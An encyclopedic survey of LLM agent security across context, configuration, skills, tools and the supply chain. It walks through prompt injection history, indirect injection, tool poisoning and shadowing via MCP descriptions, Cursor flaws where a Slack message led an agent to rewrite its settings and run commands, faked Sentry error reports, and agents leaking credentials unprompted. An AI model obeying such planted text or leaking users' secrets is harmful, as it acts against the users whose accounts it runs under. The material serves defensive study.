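# Trust domains in LLM agents: how context, configuration, skills, tools and the supply chain affect one another's security

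## How text, files, tools and packages reach one model

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output can change files, run commands and send messages. The best-known agents write software. A programmer starts Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI in a project folder and describes a job in plain language, and the agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. Other agents handle email, browse the web or manage cloud servers.

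Much of an agent's security depends on where its text comes from. Besides the user's message, the model receives file contents, replies from outside services, the project's configuration and the instructions that come with add-ons. All of this arrives as text in one request, and the agent acts on it with the user's permissions. Security engineers would normally sort such inputs into trust domains, which are classes of input or capability, each with its own authors, authority, lifetime and checks. For agents, five domains are worth distinguishing: context, configuration, skills, tools and the supply chain. Since 2022, researchers and attackers have repeatedly found ways for hostile input to one domain to reach another.

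### The loop and the harness

The model alone can only turn text into text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools named in the model's output and applies permissions. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small agent called Ark to show these parts. Its central loop is 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the harness sends the model a request, and the model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the file to read. The harness runs the tool, stores the result and adds it to the next request. The loop stops when the model's output indicates that it has finished, or when the harness reaches its limit on passes.

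Models keep nothing from one request to the next, so for each request the harness has to rebuild the context, which is all the text the model receives. In Ark, the context consists of the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the user's task, any project instructions, a summary of the work so far and the results of the four latest tool calls. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an introduction for working developers, describes a session as one large document that grows with every step. A web page the agent has just fetched sits in that document along with the user's request. The harness may add a note that the page is for information only, but the note is also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

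The harm a bad line of text can do depends on what actions the harness lets the model's output trigger. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding systems into six levels, from autocomplete (L0) to agents that start maintenance work unprompted (L5). The security risk changes at L3, where the system begins to run commands and a mistake can reach the developer's machine. It changes again at L4, where the human reviews only the finished result and a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone looks. The levels describe how a product is used, so the same product can run at L2 in the morning and at L4 overnight.

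### What one request contains

Users rarely see what their agent sends to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted these requests. They tried to run every stable release of five coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code and Anomaly's OpenCode) published before 25 August 2026, 1,911 in total. Each release ran once, in a fresh container with an empty folder, and received the same short test sentence. A local server stood in for the model provider and recorded the first request to the main model. It captured this request for 1,886 releases.

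One request from Claude Code 2.1.243 contained 74,078 characters. The user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request, the system prompt 13%, and the definitions of 20 tools 77.4%. Each tool definition gives the model a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The description of one tool, which sets several agents to work together, took up 19,290 characters, more than all the text that Claude Code itself adds to the request outside the tool definitions. Among other things, this description includes a rule of conduct that the model may use the tool only when the user has explicitly asked for such a team of agents.

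The proportions differ between agents. Tool definitions filled 72.3% of the latest Qwen Code request, 63.2% of OpenCode's, 40.5% of Codex's and 18.9% of Gemini CLI's. The user's sentence made up less than 0.1% in all five agents, partly because the test sentence had just 21 characters, but a full paragraph would still be a small fraction of the text.

Each message in a request carries a role, such as system, user or assistant, but Paixão and colleagues found that the role does not reliably show who wrote the message. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text into messages with the user role, including 60% and 48%, respectively, of the facts they supply about the environment. Both also sometimes insert a friendly acknowledgement that the model never produced and give it the assistant role. These practices are not malicious, but a defence that trusts everything under the user role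 would also trust the vendor's text.

The study captured first requests sent from an empty folder, so the captures contain no project instructions or tool results. Nearly all their text came from the agent's vendor, which the user has already decided to rely on. This limits the study, because text from strangers comes in later in the session.

### Five domains and their checks

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. The supply chain is the outside code that a project or tool downloads and runs, and the registries and marketplaces that distribute it. Pinning fixes an installation to one reviewed version, usually by a cryptographic hash.

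| Domain | Who writes it | When the agent takes it in | Authority it gets | How long it lasts | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The user, and whoever wrote the files, web pages, messages and tool results that enter the session | Throughout the session, anew in each request | In principle, orders from the user and mere information from everyone else | Until the harness trims it or the session ends | The model's training, sometimes a filter |
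| Configuration | The user, colleagues, anyone able to change the project's files | Mostly at the start of a session | Guidance for the model (instruction files) or control of the harness (settings files) | As long as the files stay in place | A one-time approval of the folder (workspace trust), code review |
| Skills | Vendors, colleagues, strangers | Name and description early, full text when a task seems to call for it | Instructions that the agent is meant to follow, often with scripts | Until someone removes the skill | The judgement of whoever installs it, marketplace scans |
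| Tools | The harness vendor, operators of tool servers | Definitions in the request, results after each call | The rights of the account or machine on which the tool acts | Until the user disconnects them, though a remote operator can change them meanwhile | Permission prompts, schemas for arguments |
| Supply chain | Authors and distributors of packages, plugins and the harness itself | At installation, at updates and whenever the code runs | Ordinary program code with the user's rights | Until the next version | Pinning, signatures, scanners |

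Configuration includes two kinds of file that are easy to confuse because they are often in the same folder. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains prose that the harness copies into the model's context, and the model may or may not follow it. The harness itself reads a settings file and applies it as any program applies its configuration. A settings file can grant permissions, start programs or connect tools.

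Ark has a file of each kind. The contents of AGENTS.md go to the model with every request, while the harness reads config.json to find out which model to call, at what address, and where to look for the access key. A hostile sentence in AGENTS.md has to sway the model, but a hostile entry in config.json only has to parse. Whoever controls the address in config.json decides which server receives the project's source code, and training the model would not prevent this.

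Content moves between domains even in normal use. Some agents save notes between sessions. Such a note starts as context, but when a later session loads it, it acts much like configuration. A plugin, which is an installable package, may bundle skills, tool-server entries and settings, so installing one can change four rows of the table at once.

### Where the boundaries run

A trust boundary is a point where something passes from one trust domain to another and should be checked. Between a package registry and a laptop, for example, the check may be a signature or a hash. Jha and colleagues stress that each boundary rests on an unspoken assumption that the party on the other side is behaving as expected. Agents are peculiar in that many crossings end in the same place, the model's context. Once a file, an issue report and a tool's description are all in the context, no boundary remains between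 them where anything could be checked.

The harness has a similar problem in its own code. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that when an agent runs on a person's own computer, the components that build the prompt, load skills and enforce permissions all have the same rights over the machine. A fault in any one of them can affect everything the agent has access to.

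Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers up to March 2026, draw seven: between user and agent, content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, the running program and its host machine, memory and future sessions, and supply chain and organisation. Jha and colleagues draw five, including one between the developer's machine and the cloud. Zhang and colleagues also draw five, but base them on the harness's code; one, for example, concerns whether an operand is safe to pass to the program that executes it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, list ten attack surfaces. They count the model's weights among the parts on which the whole system's security depends, but treat the model's output as code from an untrusted author.

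These schemes serve different purposes, so there is little point in ranking them. An auditor reading a source tree will get more from Zhang's list than from Chen's. But Chen's seven boundaries group skills, plugins and tool servers under the supply chain, which obscures how skills differ from software packages. A package is code that a machine executes, while a skill is largely prose that the agent is supposed to follow, so a scanner for malicious code may find nothing to flag in a skill.

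The 50 papers reviewed by Chen and colleagues also give an idea of what researchers had been studying. Seventeen dealt with hostile content entering the agent, and two dealt with registries and the supply chain, both from neighbouring fields.

### One request through all five domains

Valente gave the agent Ark ten tasks. In one, a test failed because a small online shop's product catalogue had an off-by-one error in its page numbering. Ark found the cause in 18 seconds with six tool calls. In most of the tasks, it listed the files, read the likely ones, proposed a patch, applied it and ran the tests again. Ark's design is cautious, since it works on a copy of the project, always runs the same test command and shows the user each patch before applying it.

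Everyday agents have more attached to them. Suppose a developer uses an agent to work on the same bug, but this agent also has a debugging skill and a connection to the team's issue tracker.

The developer opens the folder and types that the page-numbering test fails. By then the harness has read two files that the developer may never have opened. The settings file allows the test command to run without a permission prompt and names the tool server for the issue tracker. The instruction file, which the harness has copied into the context, includes a rule a colleague wrote months ago that every fix needs a test.

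The model first responds with a call to run the tests. The test program and the packages that the shop's software imports are outside code that arrives through the supply chain, and on a new machine the harness may have to download them first. This code runs under the developer's account, and the model cannot control what it does once it has started. The tests return a page of error text, which is added to the context and includes some words that the package authors chose.

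A comment in the failing test includes an issue number, so the model calls the tool server to get that issue. The server fetches it using the developer's account. The issue is a report from a customer who could not find the last few products in the catalogue, so the context now also contains text written by a stranger. If the customer had hidden instructions to the agent in the report, it would have been an indirect prompt injection. The debugging skill's name and short description have been in the context since the start, and the model now requests the full text, which includes advice to reproduce a bug before changing the code. The model reproduces the bug, reads the catalogue's source file and changes one line, and the test passes.

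Nothing went wrong, but by the time the model proposed its patch, one document contained text from seven parties: the harness vendor, the developer, the colleague, the package authors, the tool server's operator, the customer and the skill's author. Only one of them had asked for the work, and every action ran with that person's rights.

### Three older ideas

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Programs and users should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005). This is mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also keeps privileged programs from interacting more than they must. To repair the shop's catalogue, an agent needs the project's files and the test command,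 but it often has the developer's entire account, including saved passwords and access to other projects. Chen and colleagues call this ambient authority. The principle is hard to apply to agents because the least set depends on the job, and people like agents precisely because they can hand them jobs that nobody specified in advance. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests doing research on the open web in a separate session without access to the code, and having a person read the results before they come back. This is sound advice, though it makes agents somewhat less convenient.

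The term "confused deputy" comes from a nearly true story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. A timesharing company had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave the compiler the right to write there. Users could also choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code was correct until the compiler got its extra right. After that, the compiler held authority from both the operators and the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

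The company first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and permits its use, so that a user can direct the compiler only to files for which the user holds a token. An agent's problem is harder than that of the compiler, which acted for only two parties. The agent in the shop took in text from seven, all of it in plain prose with no token attached.

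Kenneth Biba worked out the matching idea for data in a report for the US Air Force, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Every program *s* and every object *o* (a file, say) gets an integrity level, written *il*, according to how much damage its corruption could do. Under the low-water mark policy, a program that reads something sinks to the level of what it has read:

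*il*′(*s*) = min( *il*(*s*), *il*(*o*) )

The program may then modify an object only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*). Biba proves that under these two rules no chain of reads and writes can move information to an object of a higher level than the one it started from. His strict policy provides the same guarantee by forbidding programs to read lower-level objects. A third variant, the ring policy, lets programs read anything and restricts only what they modify, so each program must validate its own input.

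Most agents come closest to the ring policy. They read any input they encounter, write with the user's rights, and leave validation to a model that cannot reliably tell data from instructions. Biba recognised a drawback of the safer policies. He called the behaviour of the low-water mark "rather disagreeable" because a program can lock itself out of objects it needs and cannot regain access without a restart. Under that policy, the shop's agent would have lost the right to edit the catalogue as soon as it opened the customer's report. Information-flow control, which allows or blocks an action according to where the data behind it came from, has the same problem when applied to agents.

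### Five assumptions about isolation

Chen and colleagues argue that agents undermine several assumptions of conventional security engineering, such as the assumption that a team can specify acceptable behaviour before release and test for it. People rely on five narrower assumptions when they install an agent or connect a tool to it. All five are reasonable for ordinary software, though never quite safe.

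1. **Data does not command.** A payroll program does not take orders from the names on the payroll, and where a bug lets it, programmers know how to repair the bug. In an agent's context, as Jha and colleagues put it, there is "no enforced separation between instructions and data". Software projects make the distinction harder still, because their documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as how to install the thing.

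2. **Descriptions are inert.** A label on a tool ought to inform and do nothing else. The 19,290-character description in Claude Code shows that vendors themselves use descriptions to steer the model. A stranger's tool server writes into the same field.

3. **Local files are the user's own.** This was roughly true of a home directory. It is false of a project that the user downloaded five minutes ago, whose files came from whoever published it. Coding agents read a project's source and configuration, usually without telling the user, as *Agentic AI and Security* observes.

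4. **What was reviewed is what runs.** Paixão and colleagues compared successive releases of their five agents and found that 29% of the updates changed the instructions or the tools in the first request. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release put them back a day later. These were a vendor's routine changes, in numbered releases that anyone could compare. The operator of a remote tool server can alter a description without issuing a release at all.

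5. **Parts that are safe apart are safe together.** People usually argue for an agent's safety piece by piece: the model refuses dangerous requests, someone has vetted the skills, a sandbox confines the commands. Zhang and colleagues give examples of how each argument can hold while the agent fails. Vetting a skill is of little use if the harness runs the skill's setup script before it checks permissions, and a sandbox is of little use if the harness looks for the tool outside it. Combinations of harmless abilities can fail in the same way. An agent that reads private files but cannot send anything out is fairly safe, and so is one that can send messages but has nothing private to read. A user who connects one more tool server may turn either into an agent that does both.

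## Hidden instructions and the ranking of sources, 2022 to 2024

Public examples disproved the assumption that models don't follow instructions contained in data before agents were common. In 2022, developers were building small services on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. A typical service pasted the user's text after a fixed instruction, such as "translate this into French", and returned whatever the model wrote. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which the text to be translated contained instructions to do something else, and the model followed them. Goodside also tried a longer fixed instruction, which warned that the text might contain such tricks and told the model to translate it anyway, but the model still followed the instructions in the text.

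A day later, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the application. The bot could only post replies, so the harm was mostly embarrassment.

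### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Services built on GPT-3 joined their own text to users' text in the same way.

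Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and supplies the text separately, so the database treats it as a value, whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a similar interface to GPT-3, with one field for instructions and another for data, but did not know whether anyone could build it. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such fields, and that text in the data field could still redirect it. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, as a programming language would, but another reader got around that too. "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, four days after naming it. By April 2023, Willison thought that separating the fields was extremely difficult, if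 not impossible, with the current kind of model, and sketched a design that divides the work between two models instead.

The comparison with SQL injection fails because a language model has no parser to separate instructions from data, as a database does. A harness can keep the two in separate fields, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers in between. Training affects how much weight the model gives those markers, but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair the compiler that overwrote the billing file by tying each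 permission to a particular file. David C doubts that anyone can repair a model in this way, and advises limiting what the system around it can do.

A parser would not solve the problem for agents anyway, because an agent has to follow some of the text it reads, such as a project's installation steps, and ignore the rest. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for users, compares prompt injection to phishing, where the victim must also judge which requests to trust.

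### Attacks on a user who did nothing wrong

In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* how someone outside a conversation could attack a chatbot. Chatbots had begun to search the web and read documents, so an attacker could put instructions in a web page or document that somebody else's chatbot would read. The paper called this indirect prompt injection.

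The team tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They put instructions in local copies of web pages, in comments that the browser does not display. In one test, the hidden text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name. The tester, posing as a journalist, asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the journalist's work and pen name, and later offered a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The hidden text did not specify how to do any of this. Bing Chat also accepted instructions on a page that it would have blocked if the user had typed those instructions, since its filter evidently did not cover retrieved text.

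For riskier tests, Greshake and colleagues built mock applications with simulated email, web search, an address book and a memory. In these applications, injected text reached other trust domains. One hostile email caused the model to send copies of it to everyone in the address book. In another test, the model saved part of an injection to its memory. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and then the saved text took effect again. The team also hid instructions in a software package's comments to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. These instructions sometimes worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

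The researchers did not measure success rates, because conversations vary too much for a simple count. The study therefore shows that these attacks were possible but gives little evidence of how often they would work. The researchers did find the attacks easy to write, and many worked on the first attempt. They informed OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a grey area whether this was a new vulnerability, because everyone knew prompts could steer a model.

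Greshake and colleagues saw a dilemma in filtering retrieved text as a defence against hidden instructions. A filter capable enough to recognise a disguised instruction might also follow it, while a simpler filter might miss it.

### The instruction hierarchy

In April 2024, a team at OpenAI tried to teach the model itself whose instructions count. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared existing models to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's full rights. They proposed ranking text by the type of message it arrives in:

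| Type of message | Usual source | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The application's developer | Highest |
| User message | The person using the application | Medium |
| Model output | The model's own earlier replies | Lower |
| Tool output | Web pages, search results, replies from other programs | Lowest |

The rank matters only when instructions conflict. If the developer has set up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the request fits the developer's purpose and the bot should comply. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. An instruction to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned, and so is a request unrelated to cars. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and continue with its task, or refuse if it cannot continue without following the instruction.

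They built the training examples in two ways. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They placed these parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

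For the web-browsing examples, the team started with ordinary examples of a model searching the web, then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions that would divert the first from its task. They inserted these instructions into the search results and trained the first model to give its original answer anyway. They included no examples of injections through other tools, to test whether the training would generalize to them. They also left out jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training.

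They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had the same general training but none of the examples. Resistance to attacks improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through other tools. General ability stayed about the same. Training worked far better than just describing the ranking in the system message. The trained model was sometimes too cautious, mainly on harmless requests that the team had written to look like attacks.

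The 63%, however, was for attempts to extract the system message, which are a lesser worry for a coding agent than hostile tool results. Wallace and colleagues also report no tests with attacks adapted to beat the newly trained model. The model that wrote their injections had learned to fool the version without this training. The researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

OpenAI first offered the method to developers in GPT-4o mini in July 2024 (Willison, 2024). Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that it did little against common injections and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary" (quoted in Willison, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, 2024).

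### AgentDojo

Anecdotes like Rehberger's could not show how much a defence helped or what it cost the user. In June 2024, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, published a benchmark that measures both. It simulates four workplaces, each with tools and made-up data:

| Environment | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
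| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo pairs every ordinary task with every attacker goal in the same environment. In one pair, a user asks how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. The benchmark uses the tool calls in a correct solution to place the injected text in data that the agent will read. The agent then works through the task, choosing which tools to call. When it finishes, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the appointment count was right and whether the code went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool that model too.

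They report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

These were the results for five of the ten models they tested, all facing the same generic attack:

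| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Attacks succeeded far less often against Command R+ than against the other models, but this is a poor reason to choose it, since it failed three quarters of the ordinary tasks. A weak model may follow the attacker's instructions and still fail to complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, but capability does not fully explain the differences. Claude 3 Opus was almost as useful as GPT-4o, and attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often.

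An attack's success rate also depends heavily on the attack used. One wording of the injected text worked against GPT-4o in 47.7% of pairs, while three others worked in only 4 to 6%. Choosing the best of the four wordings for each pair raised the 47.7% by about ten percentage points. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attack was weak.

The team then tried several defences on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut attack success to 27.8% and made the agent more useful, though they doubted that this would work against an attacker who knew about it. A separate detector raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Having the agent choose its tools before it read any outside data worked best, cutting attack success to 7.5%. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could not then send one. This defence fails when the agent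 cannot plan ahead, and in 17% of the pairs the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

Researchers have since extended the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes over 900 pairs, up from the original 629, so percentages from 2026 may not be comparable with those from the original version.

### Text without a rank of its own

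AgentDojo injects hostile text only into the data that tools return. The instruction hierarchy proposed by Wallace and colleagues deals mainly with the parties to a chat: a developer, a user and the outside world. They do not mention project instruction files or skills written by third parties, and so give neither a separate rank.

The rank of such a file depends on how the harness delivers it. If the agent opens AGENTS.md with a file-reading tool, its contents are tool output. Wallace and colleagues assumed for training purposes that every instruction in tool output is misaligned, so a model that learned this perfectly would ignore a colleague's rule that every fix needs a test. If the harness copies the file into the system or user message, the rule gets the rank of the developer or the user, but so does anything a stranger has added to the file. Skills present the same choice. They are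 useless if the model ignores their instructions as tool output, but ranking them higher gives whoever wrote them the authority of the developer or the user.

Even in 2024, a message's type did not reliably show who had written its contents. Wallace and colleagues themselves advised developers of a summarising bot to put the text it would summarise in the user message, whoever had written it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, describes the user role as input from users, "or a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

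By then OpenAI's ranking had grown to five levels of authority, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that context can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them. A user can therefore tell an agent to follow a project's documentation, but the model has to work out how far that permission extends. Instruction files and skills still have no level of their own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that a few fixed roles cannot represent them. But when they tested leading models with up to 12 levels, the models got only about 40% of the tasks right.

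In the original ranking, Wallace and colleagues put tool definitions in the system message, which had the highest rank, because they assumed that only the application's developer could write there.

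## Tool servers and their descriptions, late 2024 to 2026

Anthropic introduced MCP, the open standard behind most tool servers, in November 2024. Until then, a developer who wanted an agent to read an issue tracker usually wrote both the connection and the description that told the model how to use it. Under MCP, the issue tracker's operator can write both once, and any agent that supports the standard can use them. This saves a lot of work, but the text in the tool definitions now comes from whoever runs the server rather than the agent's developer.

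### How a tool reaches the model

An agent's harness contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with each tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, description and argument schema. The definition may also include a schema for the results and some hints about the tool's behaviour.
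3. The harness puts the definitions into the model's context. When the model outputs a tool's name and arguments, the client sends them to the server.
4. The server does the work and returns a result, often as text, which the harness adds to the context.

A server for an issue tracker might offer a tool that fetches an issue by its number. The server can check each call against the tool's schema and reject it if the model supplies a word instead of a number. No comparable check exists for the tool's description, which may contain any prose.

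The description also has to influence the model to be useful. MCP's tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses them itself, based on what it has read. A good description therefore explains when to use the tool, what to do beforehand and what to avoid, and a hostile description can give the same kinds of instructions.

### Hostile descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) showed that a hostile tool description could make an agent leak private files. Invariant, which sells security products for agents, built a tool server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description also told the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. Invariant connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked for a sum. The agent sent the server a private key for logging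 in to other machines and a settings file of a kind that often holds passwords for other services.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and even its expanded view hid the stolen key. As far as the user could see, the request was to add two numbers. Invariant called this attack tool poisoning.

A second experiment added a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The description of the hostile server's addition tool now contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead and did not mention the change. The attack worked without the agent calling the addition tool, because connecting the hostile server was enough to put that tool's description in the same context as the email tool's.

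In this attack, which Invariant called shadowing, the trusted server received a well-formed request from an agent with permission to send email, and it sent the email. Its position was much like that of Hardy's compiler, and an audit of its code would have found nothing wrong.

Invariant also warned that a server could present a harmless description when the user approved it and a hostile one later. Package registries have a similar problem, but an installed package normally stays the same until someone updates it, while a client fetches a remote server's descriptions repeatedly.

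Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin them with a hash and control what data may pass from one server to another. Ten days later, it released a scanner for hostile and altered descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). A hash reveals any change to a description, but someone still has to judge whether the new wording is hostile, and the hash doesn't help if the first version was already hostile.

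A company that sells a remedy ran these demonstrations on one product and reported no success rates. They still showed that tool descriptions are not inert, since one clear case is enough to establish that.

### Two flaws in Cursor

Cursor lists its tool servers in a settings file, mcp.json. The entry for a server that runs on the developer's machine consists of a name, the command that starts the server and the command's arguments. Anyone who can change such an entry can therefore run programs with the developer's permissions. In July 2025, researchers at two security companies reported separate ways to do this, listed as CVE-2025-54135 and CVE-2025-54136.

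In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor asked the user to approve each tool server entry once but tied the approval to the entry's name alone. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace its command. The new command would run without a prompt every time the colleague opened the project.

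Check Point researchers reported the problem to Cursor on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In the researchers' tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again.

This fix pins the entry in mcp.json but not the tool it leads to. If the command downloads the latest version of a package, or the entry points to a remote server, the tool can change completely while the entry's text stays the same.

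Exploiting CVE-2025-54136 required write access to the project or the developer's files, while CVE-2025-54135 required only a way to get text in front of the agent. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) gives the example of a developer who had connected Cursor to Slack through an ordinary tool server. An attacker posted a message in a public channel. When the agent fetched the message, the text led it to add an entry to mcp.json.

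Cursor wrote the agent's proposed edits to disk before the developer had accepted or rejected them, and it started any new tool server immediately, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could click "reject". A stranger's message had entered the agent's context, changed the configuration and caused code to run. Reading messages, proposing edits and starting the servers in a settings file are all normal for such a product, but Cursor was flawed because it let each step lead to the next without a person's approval.

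Abu's employer, Aim Labs, reported the flaw on 7 July, and Cursor added a patch to its code the next day. Abu gives version 1.3 as the fix, but the official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), gives version 1.3.9. The record also describes the missing check more narrowly. Cursor required approval to edit an existing settings file of this kind, but the agent could create a new one without approval. The later version number is the safer one to use when checking an old installation.

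The fix added a check to the harness but did not make the model harder to persuade, so the protection depended on the harness recognising the file. Within months, MITRE (2025) recorded another flaw, CVE-2025-59944, in which changing the capitalisation of the file's name bypassed the check on some computers. Cursor 1.7 fixed this flaw.

### Hostile text through an honest server

The Slack server in Abu's example was working as intended when it delivered a message. In June 2026, the security company Tenet reported a similar weakness in agents connected to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that lets any visitor's browser report a crash, and anyone can use the same key to send a false report.

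Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes how Tenet's researchers wrote false error reports that looked like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the reports through Sentry's tool server and carried out the false advice with the developer's rights. The attack worked 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the prompt told the agent to ignore untrusted data.

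Tenet confirmed the weakness on over 100 real targets. It also counted at least 2,388 organisations with keys that would let a stranger submit a false report, whether or not an agent there would read it. The 85% is a single figure for several agents. Tenet, like Invariant, sells protection against such attacks.

Even so, a high rate is plausible, because the developer has asked the agent to act on error reports. The instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues gives tool output the lowest rank, but here one tool result contains both Sentry's genuine guidance and a stranger's imitation of it. MCP lets a server return structured data, so Sentry could put the two in separately named fields. This would help a harness that applied different rules to each field, but for the model the field names would be one more label to take into account.

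### Leaks with no attacker

Data can end up in the wrong place without any hostile text. Over 10,000 public tool servers are available, and users often connect several at once. An agent can then read a secret through one server and write it out through another simply because that is the easiest way to finish a job. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The researchers gave agents eight tool servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a command line. None of the servers was malicious, and nobody tampered with the prompts or the data. The researchers planted fake credentials in the files, tables and web pages the agents would use, then assigned 147 office and programming tasks, such as exporting an administration page or writing a deployment script. Each fake credential was a unique string, so a program could detect a leak by searching the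 agent's later tool calls for it. Five models ran the tasks in several versions of the workspace, for 3,615 runs in total.

Some tasks required the agent to include passwords in its output, such as when a user asked it to copy everything. Li and colleagues separated these from tasks that asked for a summary, report or script, in which the agent could have left the credentials out. They call a leak in the second group policy-violating. The baseline prompt had no privacy reminder, so "policy" here means the researchers' view of what a sensible agent would do.

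| Model | Runs with a leak, all tasks | Runs with a leak, where the agent could have avoided it | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
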